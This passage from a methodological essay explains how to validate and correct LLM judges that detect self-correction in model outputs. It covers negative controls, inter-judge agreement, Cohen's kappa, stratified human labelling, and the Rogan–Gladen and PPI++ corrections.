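The recovery rate counts any rise in score, however small. If the scores were random, the last attempt would beat the first about half the time, which is roughly what the judge found. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the recoveries. In a separate test of 447 of them, the text after the restart averaged 54.5 for relevance, compared with 8.7 for steered text that began from nothing. Requiring a minimum gain, such as 20 points, would still make the rate easier to interpret.

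### Negative controls

As a control, McKenzie and colleagues turned off the steering and kept everything else the same. The judge detected no second attempts in 7,892 responses, so its false positive rate on such text is very probably below 0.04%.

But the result applies only to similar text. The unsteered responses were clear answers to easy questions, with an average score of 90.9, whereas steered text wanders and repeats itself. The smaller models' steered responses are a better test. The judge found more than one attempt in at most 1.2% of any smaller model's steered responses. If a detector does better than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of outputs it flags, so the judge's rate on that text was at most about 1.2%. If Llama-3.3-70B's steered text is no more confusing to the judge, false positives explain little of the 7.4%.

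A negative control also can't measure sensitivity, because a judge that never reported a self-correction would pass it perfectly.

Easy questions are too weak a control for reasoning models, because the outputs that are hard to judge are full of checks that change nothing. One way to build a harder control is to remove the error from a real correction. Trace (a) then becomes "17 × 4 = 68, total 408. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408." A judge should report a self-correction in the original and none in the altered copy.

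### Agreement between judges

To check the main judge, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3-32B, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Flash also judge 1,000 responses. Pairs of judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt. When both found more than one, they agreed equally often on whether the score had improved. All five judges ranked Llama-3.3-70B highest.

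This agreement among the five judges is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, but it isn't evidence that they find all recoveries, because they all used a prompt that counts only explicit restarts. If a model drops the steering topic without comment and answers the question, all five should report a single attempt and miss the recovery. Agreement measures reliability (whether judges give the same verdict) but not validity (whether the verdict is right). McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure leaves out silent recoveries.

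The same limit applies to Tsui's planted-error test, in which three judges agreed very closely even after correction for chance. Disagreement can be more informative, because it can show which definitions are unclear. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used three small models to sort the sentences of each trace into categories, all with the same definitions. The models disagreed most over whether an admitted error led to a self-correction or a change of strategy, so the definitions need to distinguish those two categories more clearly.

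People who label from a judge's prompt can also share its mistakes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the authors labelled 100 reasoning traces by the criterion in the judge's prompt and agreed with the judge almost perfectly. This shows that the judge applies the criterion as they do, but not that the criterion suits the question. People who validate a judge of self-correction should therefore label from the definition of self-correction, even if the judge's prompt is narrower.

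### A broader judge against a human

McKenzie and colleagues also built a judge for silent recoveries. The judge scored each response from 0 to 10 for how far the response moved from the steering topic back to the question, and it did not require a restart phrase. A person then rated 40 responses on the same scale without seeing the judge's scores.

The judge did well on responses that showed no recovery. Those it scored lowest averaged 0.3 from the judge and 1.4 from the human. But responses that it scored 8 or more averaged only 3.3 from the human. The researchers read the false positives and found three kinds of failure:

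- The response had been on topic from the start, and the judge treated its coherence as a recovery.
- The whole response was in a language other than English, which the judge took for a structured recovery.
- A little of the steering topic persisted throughout, and the judge saw a gradual improvement that wasn't there.

They therefore based no quantitative claim on this judge. Its first failure is a particular risk for a content-only judge of reasoning traces, because such a judge could mistake a trace that was right all along for one that recovered from an error.

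Forty human ratings were enough to reject the judge but wouldn't have been enough to approve it. Of 28 responses the judge scored above 7, the human scored only a quarter above 5. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 43%, but even 43% would be poor. The other 12 responses are too few to estimate how many recoveries the judge missed. Even if none of them had been a missed recovery, the miss rate among such responses could still have been over 20%. The 40 responses also came from several models, so there were too few from each to tell whether the judge errs more on some models than on others.

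Relying on a single rater adds a different uncertainty. This rater scored higher than the judge at the bottom of the scale and lower at the top, as someone who avoids extreme scores would. A second rater might have given the top responses 3 or 6. Finding out which would require a second set of ratings, since having the same rater score more responses wouldn't help.

### Which outputs people should read

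If people read only flagged outputs, they learn how many are false positives but don't see the self-corrections the judge missed. A random sample can include those, but if only 5% of outputs contain self-corrections, a sample of 200 will have about ten, which is too few to estimate sensitivity well.

Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately solves both problems, as long as the evaluator weights each group by its real size. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people read 200 from each group.

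| Group | Outputs | Read | Self-corrections found | Estimated in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |

The estimated rate is 780 in 10,000, or 7.8%. The judge flagged 600 of the 780, a sensitivity of 77%, and its specificity is 96%. Pooling the 400 labels without weights would overestimate sensitivity at 97% and underestimate specificity at 71%.

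The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the four self-corrections in the unflagged group. The true share of self-corrections in that group could plausibly be between 0.8% and 5%, which would put the judge's sensitivity at 57% to 90%. The best way to narrow that range is to read more unflagged outputs.

The mix of outputs also affects how to read the agreement between the five judges. They all judged the same 1,000 responses, which included every response in which the main judge had found several attempts. Those responses made up over a third of the sample but only about 2% of all the steered responses, so the researchers warn that the rates in the sample are inflated. The agreement figure can also mislead, because the effect of a disagreement on the full count depends on whether the main judge flagged the response. If two judges disagree on 100 of the 1,000 responses and the main judge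 flagged all 100, the published count is somewhat too high. If the main judge flagged none of them, it could have missed thousands of restarts in the full set.

Each model and type of text needs its own sample, because the judge's error rate may differ between them. A judge that works well on short mathematics outputs may do worse on traces with ten times as many markers.

Readers should also know as little as possible about each output. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, four experts labelled transcripts without seeing the model's name, its score or the judge's label. A correct final answer may sway people as well as judges, so readers should label each revision before they see the answer key.

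To validate a judge, people have to label the same thing the study reports. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had a judge list every backtracking step in a trace and reported how many it found. Asking people whether a trace contains any backtracking wouldn't validate that count. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), judges agreed with people 83% of the time on which of two outputs showed backtracking more explicitly. This comparison suits a study of steering, but it doesn't show that the judges can tell whether a single output contains backtracking.

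People checking a judge's verdicts should find errors quickly if they start with the hedged ones. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues) studied 30,300 labels that models gave to classroom talk, each with a short explanation. Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely as those of correct labels to rely on hedges such as "might". Checking only hedged verdicts can't give the judge's overall error rate, which requires random samples of both hedged and unhedged verdicts.

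### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement can look high when self-corrections are rare. Suppose a judge and a person label the same 100 outputs.

| | Person: self-correction | Person: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: self-correction** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Judge: none** | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 outputs, but a judge that always answered "none" would also agree with the person on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

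κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge and the person labelled independently, each using "self-correction" as often as they actually did. They would both answer "self-correction" in 0.12 × 0.10 of cases and both answer "none" in 0.88 × 0.90, for a total of 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. The judge that always answers "none" has a kappa of 0.

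Correcting for chance agreement can change the result substantially. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a programmed rule with a model-based judge on whether the evidence in 1,917 traces supported the final answer. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, so two labellers accepting answers independently at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time.

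Kappa changes with the frequency of self-corrections, even if the judge stays the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% has a kappa of 0.85 when 10% of outputs contain a self-correction, but 0.46 when 1% do. Kappa can also be erratic when there are few examples. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) reports values near or below zero for two categories that covered at most four of 50 traces, although the judge and the human annotators counted similar numbers. Published results should therefore include sensitivity and specificity as well as kappa.

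A judge's agreement with people is commonly compared with how well people agree with each other. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), the judges' kappa with two annotators was 0.71 and 0.81 on the distinction behind the main result, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.68. The judges could hardly be expected to do better. But matching the level of human agreement is less reassuring when that level is low. In *Learning How to Cube*, the judge scored 0.45 and 0.48 against two experts who reached only 0.37 with each other, which suggests that the categories need clearer definitions.

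Comparing the judge with a majority vote makes the judge look better, because voting removes some individual errors. On one measure in *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge's kappa with the majority was 0.71, while agreement among the experts was 0.40. A fairer comparison would test each expert against the majority of the others.

A judge that agrees with people on an easy label may also agree with them less on a hard one. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether models' reasoning matches their answers, reports a kappa of 0.92 between judge and people on which answer a passage supported, but 0.70 on whether the passage identified a flaw. People agreed with each other to almost the same extent on both. A self-correction depends on a flaw in an earlier claim, so the lower figure is more relevant.

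### Several classifiers on the same traces

When different classifiers label the same traces, any difference in their rates comes from the classifiers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, did this for a related question, whether a trace admits what influenced the answer. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a misleading hint had led one of 12 open models to switch to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

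- a search for 38 text patterns
- the same search, followed by a vote among three models on traces with no match
- Claude Sonnet 4 alone, looking for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer

The table shows the share of traces each classifier accepted. Sycophancy hints attribute the wrong answer to someone the model might defer to, such as a professor.

| Traces | Patterns | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
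|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Sycophancy hints | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

For sycophancy hints, the second classifier accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet accepted. Nearly all of the 883 were pattern matches, because the vote had added almost nothing to the pattern search for these hints. In Young's example, a trace mentions the professor's suggestion, then works through the chemistry and reaches the same answer. The search accepts the trace because it mentions the hint, but Sonnet rejects it because the analysis seems to support the answer independently. A keyword rule and a semantic judge differ over "wait" in much the same way.

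The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and vote but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young attributes the gaps to different definitions, which fits the sycophancy results well. But the classifiers weren't all given the same amount of text. The voting models received at most 4,000 characters of each trace. *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, reports that Sonnet received up to 8,000, with the middle removed from longer traces. Some disagreements may therefore concern passages that some classifiers never received.

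Neither study has human labels, so we can't tell which classifier was most accurate. *Lie to Me* explains that labelling thousands of cases by hand was too expensive and uses agreement between classifiers to assess validity instead. A few hundred labels would have been enough for a useful estimate, especially if they had covered both agreements and disagreements between the classifiers. Young suggests a smaller human-labelled sample for future work.

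Young also recommends running at least two classifiers and publishing the range of their results. This is cheap, since Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 traces cost $48.99. But the true rate can fall outside the range. For example, if every classifier in a study of self-correction misses silent corrections, the true rate may be higher than any of their estimates.

### Correcting the observed rate

Once people have measured a judge's errors, an evaluator can correct its count. Let θ be the true rate of self-correction. The judge flags outputs for two reasons: it detects real self-corrections, and it wrongly flags some of the rest. The observed rate is therefore

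observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model-based judges.

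Suppose two models each correct themselves in 10% of outputs, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for model A but 0.60 for model B, perhaps because B's traces are long and full of confirmatory checks. For each model, the judge finds 90 of the 100 real self-corrections in 1,000 outputs. It also wrongly flags 18 of A's other 900 outputs and 360 of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
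|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 45% |
| Calculation | (0.108 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 | (0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

The judge's errors account for the whole gap between the raw counts, in which B appears to correct itself four times as often as A. A's raw rate happens to be nearly right because the judge's few false positives on A almost cancel the ten corrections it missed.

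Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. A judge with the error rates for model B overestimates any true rate below 80%.

### How uncertain specificity widens the interval

The evaluator has to estimate specificity from a sample, and small errors in the estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. If B's estimated specificity were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate would be 18%. At 0.55 the corrected rate would be zero, and at any lower estimate it would be negative. Errors of five points are common when the sample has only 100 outputs that people labelled as containing no self-correction.

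The confidence interval should reflect this. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs judged, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The human-labelled sample has m₀ outputs without a self-correction and m₁ with one. The table gives 95% intervals for the two models from this formula, without the paper's small adjustments for small samples.

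| Human labels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 7.8% to 12.2% | 3.8% to 16.2% |
| 500 outputs of each kind | 7.5% to 12.5% | 0.1% to 19.9% |
| 100 outputs of each kind | 6.4% to 13.6% | 0% to 28.4% |

B's interval is wide partly because the formula divides by the square of (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Before squaring, that value is 0.88 for A and only 0.50 for B. When self-corrections are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. At a true rate of 10%, the formula multiplies uncertainty about specificity by 0.81 and uncertainty about sensitivity by 0.01, so most of the labelling effort should go to outputs without a self-correction. Judging more outputs doesn't help once uncertainty about the judge's errors dominates.

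Ignoring this uncertainty leads to false confidence. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that rated 1,000 outputs, with 200 human labels to estimate its errors. Intervals based on the raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

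Using only the human labels is sometimes better than using them to correct the judge. If people label 200 random outputs and 10% contain a self-correction, the labels alone give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. By the same formula, using those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on a very large set of outputs gives a margin of about 3 points for model A but 13 for model B, so the judge makes the estimate for B much worse. In Lee and colleagues' test on human preferences between chatbot responses, none of seven judges did better than human labels alone, although one did on an easier benchmark.

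PPI++ avoids the choice by weighting the judge according to how informative it is. It takes the rate in the human-labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all outputs and its rate on that sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the best fraction, which is about 0.82 for model A and 0.18 for model B. If the judge is uninformative, the fraction is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the Rogan–Gladen estimate with PPI++ and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient.

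### When the correction makes a false gap larger

To save labels, an evaluator might measure the judge's errors on one model and use them to correct the counts for another. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate still works if the labelled sample has a different share of positive cases, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same, and they may change with the model. Correcting model B's count with model A's specificity gives (0.45 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, or 49%, which widens the false gap from 34 points to 39.

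Fiedler found the same problem in real data, where Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
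| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Both intervals excluded zero, so both wrong results looked convincing. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval still missed the true value.

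Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, a clear warning against using shared error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between models, with an interval for each figure. A large difference rules out shared error rates, but a small one doesn't guarantee that they are safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen.

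A study that compares self-correction in two models therefore needs human labels for both. It should report the raw and corrected rates, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the number of labels used to estimate them. If J is close to zero for either model, no correction formula can make the comparison reliable, and the evaluator needs a better judge or enough human labels to do without one.
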